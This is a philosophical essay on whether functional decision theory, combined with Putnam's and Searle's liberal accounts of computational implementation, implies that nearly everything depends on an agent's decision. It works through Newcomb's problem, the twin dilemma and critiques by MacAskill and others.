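# Does functional decision theory imply that an agent controls everything? The argument from liberal implementation

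## What functional decision theory says depends on a decision

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how an agent ought to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two main theories at the time, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). It says that an agent should treat her choice as the output of a mathematical function and pick the output whose consequences would be best. Anything else that computes the same function, such as a twin who reasons exactly as she does, then seems to depend on her decision. This leads to an objection. On an undemanding view of what it takes to compute something, even a rock computes any function one likes, so nearly everything would seem to depend on an agent's decision. To judge the objection, one has to know what FDT means by dependence and what it is for a physical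 thing to compute a function.

### Two dilemmas and three theories

CDT, EDT and FDT are all theories of expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much she wants it. For each option she then weights the utilities by the probabilities of the outcomes and adds them up:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical for option a, meaning the picture of the world the agent constructs to evaluate a. The three theories share this formula but disagree about how she constructs the picture, which the hooked arrow represents. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, ranks them by how much of the world the agent changes when she imagines acting differently. In her imagination, she changes a great deal under EDT, very little under CDT, and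 an amount in between under FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. (The dollars stand for utility, so neither twin cares about the other's winnings.)

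Under CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. A CDT agent defects, because she cannot affect what happens in the other room, and whatever happens there, she is $1,000 better off if she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act that has the best expected outcome, given that she performs it. An EDT agent cooperates, because if she supposes that she has cooperated, she should expect that her twin has too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She regards the reasoning in both rooms as a single process, asks what it should conclude, and finds that she is richer if it concludes in favour of cooperation.

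David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had first described in print ten years earlier. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has since left. Should the agent take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing")?

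For the EDT agent, box B is full with probability 0.99 if she one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same product when they discuss FDT.) If she two-boxes, the probability that box B is full is 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. The CDT agent reasons that the money is either already there or it isn't. Since her act cannot change the probability p that it is there, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, and she takes both boxes. A competent predictor will have predicted this, so she usually gets $1,000. The FDT agent, like the EDT agent, values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. She imagines her decision function, the function from her situation to her choice, having each output in turn,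 and lets the prediction vary with it.

After fifty-seven years of debate, philosophers have not agreed on which of these agents is right (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*). Neal sides with CDT.

FDT and EDT have so far given the same advice by the same calculations, but they disagree in a third case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that an arterial lesion both makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and freedom from cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that renaming the variables in the EDT agent's beliefs about Newcomb's problem gives her beliefs about smoking, so she refrains from smoking by the same calculation that led her to take one box. The CDT agent can also reuse her beliefs this way, and she smokes. The FDT agent cannot, because a prediction of her choice depends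 on her decision function but the lesion does not. She takes one box and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize the smoking case, which requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, and they advise philosophers to drop it. But the case shows that FDT needs a principled distinction between things that depend on a decision function and things that are merely correlated with an act.

### Subjunctive dependence

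Functional decision theory uses a relation called subjunctive dependence to determine what depends on a decision. If two physical systems are "computing the same function", the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if the machines differ in design and no signal passes between them. They can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck one of the circuits. The match might have a common cause, since all calculators on Earth share a good deal of history. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore move the second calculator to the other side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still agree because both machines are computing the same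 sum, but a causal explanation of the agreement is now much harder to find.

Colour works differently. Suppose that the calculator in Paris is pink and that another one in Tokyo happens to be pink too. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so its colour is correlated with the colour of the one in Paris but doesn't depend on it.

Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence as a special case. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe who watches the Paris calculator and writes down whatever it displays. Her note subjunctively depends on the calculator's output, because it would have been different if the display had been different. But the scribe does no adding, and the one-sentence definition mentions only systems that compute the function. The relation must therefore be wider than the definition, which is best read as giving one sufficient condition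 for dependence.

Newcomb's predictor also falls outside the definition, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her. She has an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, which could be a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation, but she does not literally implement the function. They hold that the representation is enough to make her prediction depend on the function's output. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write more freely of predictors who run a copy or near copy of the agent's decision procedure. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts. In that case, he says, the chooser cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and even CDT recommends taking one box. FDT does not need to settle how good predictors work, because either an accurate representation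 or a running copy is enough. The objection from rocks needs only the claim about running copies, that the behaviour of whatever computes the function depends on the function.

Yudkowsky and Soares use subjunctive dependence to say how an FDT agent constructs her hypotheticals. She supposes that her decision function has a certain output on her present input. She then changes "all and only" those things that subjunctively depend on the output, and holds everything else fixed. In the twin dilemma, both twins' acts change together, while the payoffs and the layout of the building stay the same. According to FDT, the CDT agent changes too little, since she leaves out the twin, and the EDT agent changes too much, since she lets the lesion vary with her smoking. Because the FDT agent must change everything that depends on the output, she may not leave out an unlikely object that turns out to depend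 on her decision function just because including it seems silly.

The formal version is

FDT(P, G, x) = the option a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P stands for her beliefs, x for her observations, V for utility and E for expected value. G is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation: one sets a variable by hand and recalculates whatever lies downstream of it. In CDT the agent sets the variable for her physical act. In FDT she sets a variable for the output of her decision function, and the FDT on the right-hand side of the formula is the name of that variable. In Newcomb's problem one arrow runs from it to her act and another to the prediction, and a separate variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99.

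Functional decision theory distinguishes a predictor from a lesion only through the graph G, which it takes as given. Pearl explains how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has a similar account for the non-causal arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), decision theorists are not always strict even about ordinary causal graphs, and tend to treat them as heuristic devices rather than mathematical objects.

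The authors acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that a function's output on a given input is logically necessary. If the decision function yields one-boxing here, there is no possible world in which it yields two-boxing on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Topper supposes that option b is best and that the agent's function f is a good one, so that f(x) = b. To find out that b is best, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c, which is impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible, or counterlogical if the impossibility is logical.

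Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent could avoid the impossible supposition by asking instead what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor has modelled the function she uses. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would have to imagine that the predictor treats the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which is the same supposition again. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a good theory of such suppositions is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is likely a contradiction.

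I doubt that the comparison goes all the way.

A mathematician who explores a conjecture's consequences does not know whether it is false, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to be able to suppose that she two-boxes even when she is almost certain that she won't. Soares and Levinstein say that no full theory of counterlogicals exists yet, and that they lack a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

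The FDT agent does not think that a signal travels from her to her twin, or backwards in time to the predictor. When Soares and Levinstein write that she has "control" over the output of her twin's algorithm, they mean that the twin's output varies with hers in the hypotheticals by which she ought to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these hypotheticals as tools that an agent makes for choosing, like notes on scratch paper. They also take no view on what computations are, and say that they speak of a function that agents implement only to simplify the exposition.

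### Functions, algorithms and physical systems

This lack of detail is harmless in the twin dilemma, where the twins reason alike by stipulation. In other cases, someone has to determine whether a given object computes a given function, which requires distinguishing a few notions.

A function pairs inputs with outputs but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. Addition, for example, pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. An algorithm is a particular step-by-step method. One schoolchild might add the columns and carry the tens, while another might start at 6288 and count up 1048 steps. They follow different algorithms but compute the same function. A physical process, such as the movement of a pencil or the currents in a chip, carries out the algorithm.

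For Yudkowsky and Soares, dependence requires systems to compute the same function, so the calculators in their example may differ in design. Soares and Levinstein usually write "algorithm" instead. Read strictly, this is a more demanding condition, because two systems could always give the same outputs and still work in different ways, but Soares and Levinstein relax it by admitting near copies. The choice between function and algorithm affects how many physical systems count as instances of the agent, that is, as implementing her decision function.

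Mathematicians define functions and algorithms abstractly, without asking whether anything physical carries them out. This leaves the question of how a concrete system can perform such a computation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the "problem of computational implementation". Philosophers often discuss it using a very simple abstract machine, the finite-state automaton, which has finitely many states and a table of which state follows which, given the input. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked; a coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that some automata have no input, so their table lists only the state that must follow each state.

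A mapping from physical states to computational states connects the abstract table to the metal turnstile. An engineer who builds a calculator uses a similar mapping when she counts every voltage in a low range as 0 and every voltage in a high range as 1. The simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s, says that implementation requires nothing more than such a mapping. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if and only if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that, for every step in the computation from a state s1 to a state s2, if the system is in a physical state that maps to s1, it goes into one that maps to s2. Since a physical system has vastly more states than an automaton, one first sorts the physical states into types and then maps the types, as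 *Computation in Context* (2024) does.

The account is appealing partly because it doesn't mention materials. Silicon, brass gears and nerve cells can all implement the same automaton, so an agent and a computer simulation of her can count as computing the same function. But the account doesn't limit how one may sort the physical states. The "if" in its second condition is also weak, so the condition holds as long as the system never actually breaks the rule, even if it would have broken it in other circumstances.

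An agent who wants to follow FDT outside a thought experiment therefore has to ask which physical systems compute her decision function, because her graph needs an arrow to each one. Putnam himself and John Searle, another American philosopher, later argued that if any mapping counts, those systems include rocks and walls.

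## How a rock can be said to implement any automaton

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued against functionalism, a theory he had helped to found in the 1960s. Functionalism holds that to have a mind is to have the right computational organization. Philosophers saw it as an advantage of the theory that a brain and a machine made of different materials could share a mental state. Putnam came to think that this flexibility had no limit. Chalmers reports that he claimed as a theorem that every ordinary open system realizes every abstract finite automaton. If so, a rock implements whatever automaton a human brain implements, and a functionalist would have to accept that the rock has a mind.

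Others had suspected something like this before Putnam gave a proof. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, credits an early version to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun implements the functional organization of a human being if one groups the water's states in a suitable way. Philosophers still call the example "Hinckfuss's pail".

### Putnam's theorem

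An open system, in Putnam's sense, is one that isn't shielded from its surroundings. Almost everything is an open system, including a rock. The rock's maximal state at a given moment is its complete physical state at that moment. Every maximal state the rock could be in is a point in its phase space. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock traces a path through this space, even if it looks still.

Putnam relies on two physical principles. The first, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, is that an ordinary open system is in different maximal states at different times. Putnam argues that every such system receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from a natural clock, which keep it from ever repeating a state exactly. Chalmers is not sure that this holds everywhere, since signals from several sources could cancel out, but he accepts the principle because the theorem would still be strong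 if it covered only systems that never repeat a state. The second, the Principle of Continuity, is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, which Shagrir finds natural enough in classical physics.

Putnam then takes an automaton without inputs that has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it changes state once a minute for seven minutes, it runs through ABABABA. He shows in four steps that the rock implements it:

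1. He cuts the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so that every moment belongs to exactly one of them.
2. For each interval, he collects all the maximal states that the rock passes through. This gives him seven regions of phase space, s1 to s7, and no two of them overlap, because the rock never repeats a maximal state.
3. He defines a physical state a as the disjunction s1 ∨ s3 ∨ s5 ∨ s7. In other words, the rock is in a whenever its maximal state lies in any of those four regions. He defines b as s2 ∨ s4 ∨ s6.
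4. He maps a to A and b to B.

(The small letters are Chalmers's. Putnam uses A and B both for the states of the rock and for those of the automaton.)

The rock goes through the states abababa, which the mapping turns into ABABABA. Whenever the automaton's table requires a move from A to B, the rock moves from a state that maps to A into one that maps to B, and likewise from B to A. On the simple mapping account, this is enough for the rock to implement the automaton.

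The same method works for any automaton without inputs, because its starting state and table fix the whole sequence of states that follows. We divide the rock's history into as many intervals as the sequence has steps, and pair each computational state with the disjunction of the rock's regions for the intervals in which that state occurs. The intervals can be any length. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) summarizes the proof as holding a region of space-time constant and slicing it up in as many different ways as one likes.

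The construction shows only that a suitable mapping exists. Shagrir separates the premise that every physical object has a structure-preserving mapping to every automaton from the premise that such a mapping is enough for implementation. Putnam's conclusion requires both. Most of his critics accept that he has found a mapping but deny that it is enough.

A common objection is that the state a is unnatural, because its regions need have nothing in common except that the mapping groups them together. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, replies that there is nothing wrong with disjunctive states in themselves. A rock can have the same thermal energy in a vast number of different microscopic arrangements, and a single computational state of a desktop computer can correspond to different electrical signals in different components. But these examples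 show only that some disjunctive states are legitimate. Arrangements with the same thermal energy have similar effects on a thermometer, while s1 and s3 need not share anything comparable. Chalmers does not press the objection, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out states like a.

Chalmers also points out that Putnam's states keep the same meaning over time, contrary to one misreading. Putnam uses clock times only to pick out the physical conditions that belong to state a. The list is then fixed, so if the rock were in one of those conditions next Tuesday, it would be in state a then too.

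Putnam used the Principle of Continuity to argue that the rock's being in a causes it to go into b, not merely that b follows a. According to Putnam, a mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in a at a certain moment, and knew the conditions at its boundary at that moment, could work out the rock's exact maximal state. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, the being could then work out everything the rock does next, including its passage into b. Chalmers rejects this step because it lets the being know in advance what will reach the rock from outside.

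### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar result with a shorter argument. He was criticizing the view that brain processes are computational. Its defenders often stressed that a computer can be made of almost anything. Ned Block had described logic gates that work using cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a flock of trained pigeons. Searle thought this should have worried them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. By contrast, he argued, something is a computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states, and one can do that with any object.

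Searle claimed that the wall behind him was "right now implementing the Wordstar program", a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall implements every program, including any that the brain implements.

Searle did not prove that the pattern exists. Sprevak fills in the reasoning, updating the program to Microsoft Word. A brick wall typically contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, along with many vibrations and electromagnetic changes. Searle thinks that, with so much activity, at least one pattern is almost certain to match the electrical activity in a desktop computer. Sprevak notes that one could reasonably ask Searle to demonstrate this, and that the argument might not apply to small or simple objects. Neither worry affects Putnam's argument, because he constructs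 the pattern himself and needs only an object whose history does not repeat.

Jack Copeland supplied a proof for Searle's claim in 1996. As Shagrir explains it, Copeland starts with a description of a machine and its algorithm, and asks whether one can label the parts of an object so that the description is true of it. One always can if the object has enough distinguishable parts. Copeland worked this out for register machines, which are simple computers that store numbers in a set of slots. His labelling succeeds because he allows a register to be in one part of the wall at one moment and in another part at the next. He went on to criticize the notion of implementation behind this result. According to Schweizer, Copeland regarded his theorem as essentially restating an objection that Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that physics gives us knowledge only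 of the world's structure. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it has enough members, so knowing only the world's structure would amount to little more than knowing how many things there are.

Putnam finds computations in the succession of states of the whole rock and can ignore what its parts are doing, whereas Searle and Copeland find them in the wall's microstructure.

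Putnam concludes that functionalism fails as a theory of mind, whereas Searle concludes that nothing is a computer except relative to an observer. An object has mass whether or not anyone takes an interest in it, but Searle thinks that a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. In his words, "syntax is essentially an observer relative notion". The wall therefore matters less to him than it has to his readers. He concedes that one could probably exclude it by tightening the definition of computation, for example by requiring causal relations among the program's states and someone able to program and control the device. But he thinks that even a laptop that met this stricter definition would run WordStar only relative to its users. Denying that the wall runs WordStar therefore does not answer his main argument.

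### How many systems and how many computations

The claim that computation is everywhere can be stronger or weaker, depending on how many systems it covers and how many computations it attributes to each. Shagrir distinguishes limited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs at least one computation, from unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs every computation.

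The limited claim is that every system implements some automaton. In an earlier paper, *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir agrees with Chalmers on this, since a rock implements an automaton with a single state that it never leaves. The claim is fairly modest, because a laptop still implements many automata that the rock does not.

The unlimited claim removes that difference. Shagrir illustrates this with factoring numbers into primes. Trying every possible factor takes exponentially longer as the numbers grow, and computer scientists have worked hard to find faster methods. If the unlimited claim is true, this work is pointless, since any rock already implements the slow method and all the faster ones at the same time.

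Most of the arguments fall between these extremes, and Searle's wording changed. In 1990 he wrote that for any program there is *some* sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. Taken alone, this is hard to deny, because an ordinary computer would qualify. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), as Shagrir quotes it, he wrote that *any* sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. This version covers walls and stomachs, but not objects that are too simple.

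Putnam's theorem covers nearly every system, including simple ones, but it applies only to finite automata without inputs and outputs. Putnam says one cannot map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states.

An FDT agent can accept the limited claim that a rock computes something or other. The rock's computation matters to her only if it is her own decision function.

### A rock that takes one box

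A toy agent shows how that could happen. She faces Newcomb's problem, and she is an automaton with four states. In state A she considers the problem. In state B she works out what taking only the opaque box is worth, and in state C she does the same for taking both boxes. She then enters the state ONE-BOX, in which she takes the opaque box, and she stays there. (The letters of the states have nothing to do with the names of the boxes.) Her table is

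A → B → C → ONE-BOX → ONE-BOX

Suppose that she spends a minute in each state and that there is a rock outside her window. Following Sprevak, who uses four regions in his version of Putnam's proof, one can divide the rock's path during those four minutes into the regions r1, r2, r3 and r4. The mapping f then makes the rock an instance of the agent:

f(r1) = A, f(r2) = B, f(r3) = C, f(r4) = ONE-BOX

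When the agent goes from A to B, the rock goes from a region that maps to A into one that maps to B, and the same holds for the other transitions in the table. She stays in ONE-BOX for the rest of the period, and the rock stays in r4. Under the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements her, even if nobody writes f down.

A second agent follows causal decision theory. She also deliberates through states A, B and C, but ends in TWO-BOX. The same rock implements her under a mapping g that agrees with f on the first three regions but sends r4 to TWO-BOX. A third agent, the automaton Sprevak uses, alternates between A and B and never decides. Mapping the rock to her requires disjunctions, so the mapping h sends r1 ∨ r3 to A and r2 ∨ r4 to B.

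| Minute | Region of the rock | One-boxer (f) | Two-boxer (g) | Ditherer (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | r2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | r3 | C | C | A |
| 4 | r4 | ONE-BOX | TWO-BOX | B |

The rock is in the same physical condition in every column, and nothing about r4 makes it more like taking one box than taking two. No single mapping sends r4 to both choices, so there is no contradiction. But the simple mapping account gives no reason to prefer f to g, so on that account the rock implements all three agents at once.

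The agent could not use the rock to find out what she is going to do, because no one can know that f rather than g is the right mapping for her without already knowing how her deliberation ends. A calculator's engineer, by contrast, settles the mapping before anyone enters a sum, so people can learn something new from the display. In *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, Norton (2009) guessed that whatever maps the rock's path onto the behaviour of a normal computer would have to be as richly structured as a computer itself, and that this might distinguish the bad cases from the good ones. His guess is a reason to look for a stricter account of implementation, but it does not show that the rock fails the simple one, which requires only that a mapping exist, however complicated it is and whoever has to work it out.

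### A single run without inputs

Putnam defines his regions by what the rock actually did, so his proof doesn't show what the rock would have done if anything had been different. Sprevak imagines that one extra photon hits the rock at the start, or that the rock is a trillionth of a degree warmer. The rock might then have gone from r1 to a region that f does not map to any state, while the agent would still have gone on to B.

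The proof also leaves out states that the agent never enters. Suppose her table has a fifth state, D, which leads to B. She started in A, so she never reaches D, and f pairs D with nothing. One could pair D with a region that the rock never visits, but then the condition that the rock goes into a B-region whenever it is in a D-region would hold only because the rock is never in a D-region. Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, says Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one particular run. In Chalmers's view, a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the rest of the table.

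The lack of inputs is a separate limitation, and it matters especially for decision theory because a decision function covers many possible situations. For example, an FDT agent would take both boxes if the predictor in Newcomb's problem were right only half the time, since taking one box would then be worth $500,000 and taking both would be worth $501,000. An automaton with inputs can represent choices that vary with the situation, because the same state can lead to ONE-BOX on one input and to TWO-BOX on another. The toy agent has no inputs. Newcomb's problem is built into her starting state, and her table does not cover any other situation. The rock therefore matches at most one entry in a decision function, the choice for the situation she is actually in, though that is the entry she has to consider under FDT.

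## The argument from liberal implementation to universal control

The rock outside the agent's window takes one box only under a mapping that nobody has any reason to write down, but it is not obvious that an FDT agent may ignore the rock for that reason. If she accepts the simple mapping account of implementation, nearly everything around her implements her decision function, so under FDT nearly everything seems to depend on what she decides. A critic can use this as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a view by deriving an absurdity from it.

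### The premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. An agent should evaluate an option by imagining that her decision function outputs it, and should change all and only those things that subjunctively depend on that output. (This is FDT's claim about dependence.)
2. A physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states fits its actual history. (This is liberal implementation, the view behind the simple mapping account.)
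3. If a system implements a function, the system's behaviour subjunctively depends on the function's output. (This is the bridge principle, which connects implementation with dependence.)
4. No correct theory of choice tells an agent to imagine nearly the whole physical world changing along with her decision.

Given liberal implementation, Putnam's construction shows that nearly every physical system implements the agent's decision-making automaton. The bridge principle then implies that the behaviour of nearly every system depends on her output. So when she imagines deciding differently, FDT requires her to imagine nearly everything changing, which premise 4 rules out. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to give up at least one premise, and the critic proposes giving up the one about FDT.

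The critic doesn't need Putnam's full theorem. In 2002 Bishop argued for the weaker result that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a given program on a given input. An agent deliberates for a finite time about one situation, so the weaker result covers her if matching a trace counts as implementing. The rock doesn't have to exist at the same time as the agent, either. If the argument works, the behaviour of a rock in the Jurassic depended on whether she would take one box, because Putnam's intervals can lie anywhere in a rock's history and, under FDT, yesterday's prediction can depend on today's decision.

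Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish CDT from FDT using types and tokens. (The word "rock" printed twice is two tokens of one type.) A CDT agent intervenes on a token, her own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. This lets the FDT agent control her twin's act, which is another token of the same type. On a liberal view of implementation, nearly every object counts as another token. The bridge principle is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence, though one can still ask whether implementing a function is enough to make a system depend on it.

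Premise 4 needs more defence than it seems to. An FDT agent uses hypotheticals to choose what to do, so the critic has to show that they lead to bad advice, not just that nobody can move a boulder by making a decision.

The smoking case, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use, shows this. An FDT agent smokes because she holds the lesion fixed while she varies her decision. But an artery is an open system, so under liberal implementation it implements her decision function, and by the bridge principle she can no longer hold the artery's state fixed. If she uses a mapping that pairs smoking with a diseased artery and refraining with a healthy one, smoking is worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000, so she refrains, as an EDT agent would. If she pairs smoking with the healthy artery instead, smoking is worth $991,000 and refraining $10,000. A mapping has to fit only what actually happens, and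 she knows neither the state of her artery nor what she will choose. She therefore has no basis for preferring either pairing, and FDT loses the distinction between predictors and lesions that was supposed to set it apart from EDT.

### Calculators and the economy

The philosopher William MacAskill has come closest to making this argument, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which compares two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign marks negative numbers in that country, as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people there write the sign in front of positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm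 in different notations. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about whether the two are "really" running the same algorithm, only two physical processes that can be interpreted in various ways.

He applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem. Whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how one interprets its symbols, and he thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. FDT recommends taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another. He adds that the problem would remain even if FDT required only similar algorithms, because similarity also depends on interpretation.

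MacAskill thinks the best reply would be a convincing account of when two processes perform the same computation. But he objects that almost all existing accounts rely on mappings, and several mappings can fit one process. Very many processes would then run very many algorithms at once. Suppose the process underlying some part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm (to be isomorphic with it). When she imagines her algorithm giving a different output, she has to imagine a different economy too, and this will probably change the value of the imagined world for reasons unrelated to her choice.

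This could change what the FDT agent does in Newcomb's problem, where she values one-boxing at $979,000 more than two-boxing. Suppose she owns shares, and in her hypotheticals the market falls if her function outputs one-boxing and rises if it outputs two-boxing. If the difference is worth more than $979,000 to her, she takes both boxes. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, agreed in the comments on MacAskill's essay that a successful account of computation should not have this consequence.

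*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) repeats both points and quotes the passages about the calculators and the economy at length. It adds that FDT's defenders can't settle the matter by checking whether two systems always give the same output, because FDT distinguishes systems that share an algorithm from systems whose outputs are merely correlated. The essay concludes that any solution would probably have bizarre implications for "unrelated algorithms that happen to be isomorphic".

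Neither critic mentions rocks or walls. The full-strength argument is a reconstruction that combines their criticisms with Putnam's theorem, and no critic of FDT seems to have published it in this form. People who write about both implementation and decision theory tend to discuss them separately. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, for example, treats the rock as a problem for computational theories of consciousness. Oesterheld does connect the two subjects in *Naturalized induction*, where he suspects that claims about which algorithm a physical process implements can't be objectively true or false. But he uses this suspicion against EDT and CDT, and he exempts "logical decision theories", the family that includes FDT.

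A similar-sounding objection to FDT is that it requires agents to suppose something impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent falsely supposes that her decision function outputs two-boxing, and reasons as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, she can conclude that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. MacAskill has a related worry. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one whose laws of nature are so different that it has no atoms and nothing of value. These problems would remain even if only the agent and her twin implemented her decision function. Solving them would not stop the rock from counting as another instance of that function.

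### Everything, some things, or nothing definite

Critics could draw three conclusions from this material. The most dramatic is that everything depends on an agent's decision. This conclusion requires FDT's claim about dependence, the bridge principle and liberal implementation at nearly full strength. An account of implementation that excluded most rocks, but not all, would still block it.

The economy example supports a more modest conclusion, that some irrelevant things depend on the agent's decision. The critic can argue for this without assuming liberal implementation. She needs only one unintended instance, a system that counts as implementing the decision function although nobody would take it for a copy or model of the agent. Even a strict account of implementation might allow one by accident.

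But the critic then needs evidence of a match. MacAskill supposes that part of the economy matches the agent's algorithm without giving a reason to think so, and a person's decision function covers an enormous range of situations. An agent who is unsure whether there is a match should weight its effects by its probability. If she thinks the chance is one in a million, the swing in the market would have to be worth about $979 billion to her to change her choice in Newcomb's problem. Under liberal implementation, by contrast, she can be nearly certain that the match exists.

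Critics might instead conclude that it is indeterminate what depends on her decision. The calculators are meant to show this, but the conclusion assumes that there are no facts about implementation until someone supplies an interpretation, which is closer to Searle's view than to Putnam's. Liberal implementation is incompatible with that premise. On the liberal view, it is a fact that the rock implements the one-boxer, the two-boxer and the ditherer, because all three mappings exist whether or not anyone uses them. It is therefore definite what depends on the agent, even though the list is absurdly long.

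The argument for indeterminacy also needs more than the bridge principle that whatever implements a function depends on it. To show that no fact settles whether the prediction depends on the agent, the critic must also rule out every other source of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a prediction to depend on a decision function that the predictor represents but does not implement. MacAskill anticipates this by claiming that representation is also a matter of interpretation, but the calculator example alone does not establish that claim.

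The conclusions would also damage FDT in different ways. FDT gives bad advice if irrelevant things depend on a decision, and no advice if it is indeterminate what depends on it, which is why Bentham's Bulldog calls it "a collection of suggestions" rather than a theory. A critic can't consistently hold both that everything definitely depends on a decision and that there is no fact about what does, but she can offer them as alternatives. MacAskill in effect does this, arguing that FDT's advice is indeterminate without an account of implementation, and that under a typical mapping account too much depends on the agent.

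### Treating isomorphic processes alike

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, one reader replied to the calculator example by observing that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic". Two processes are isomorphic if one can pair their states one to one so that each step in one process corresponds to a step between the paired states in the other. Here, every number on the ordinary display is paired with its negative on the foreign one. The reader then imagined a predictor whose simulation of the agent answers in French. The agent compares the case where she outputs "one-box" and the simulation outputs "une boite" with the case where she outputs "two-box" and the simulation outputs "deux boites". She prefers the first, and she never has to decide whether she and the simulation run the "same" algorithm.

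This is a good answer to the charge of indeterminacy. The agent doesn't need to settle the case of the calculators, which some philosophers would do by asking what the signs mean to the people who use them. The sum determines the foreign machine's display whether we describe the machine as adding or as adding and then negating. Similarly, the predictor fills box B if the simulation ends in the state that corresponds to the agent's taking one box. Renaming that state doesn't change what she does when she sees it, so it gives the agent no reason to take both boxes.

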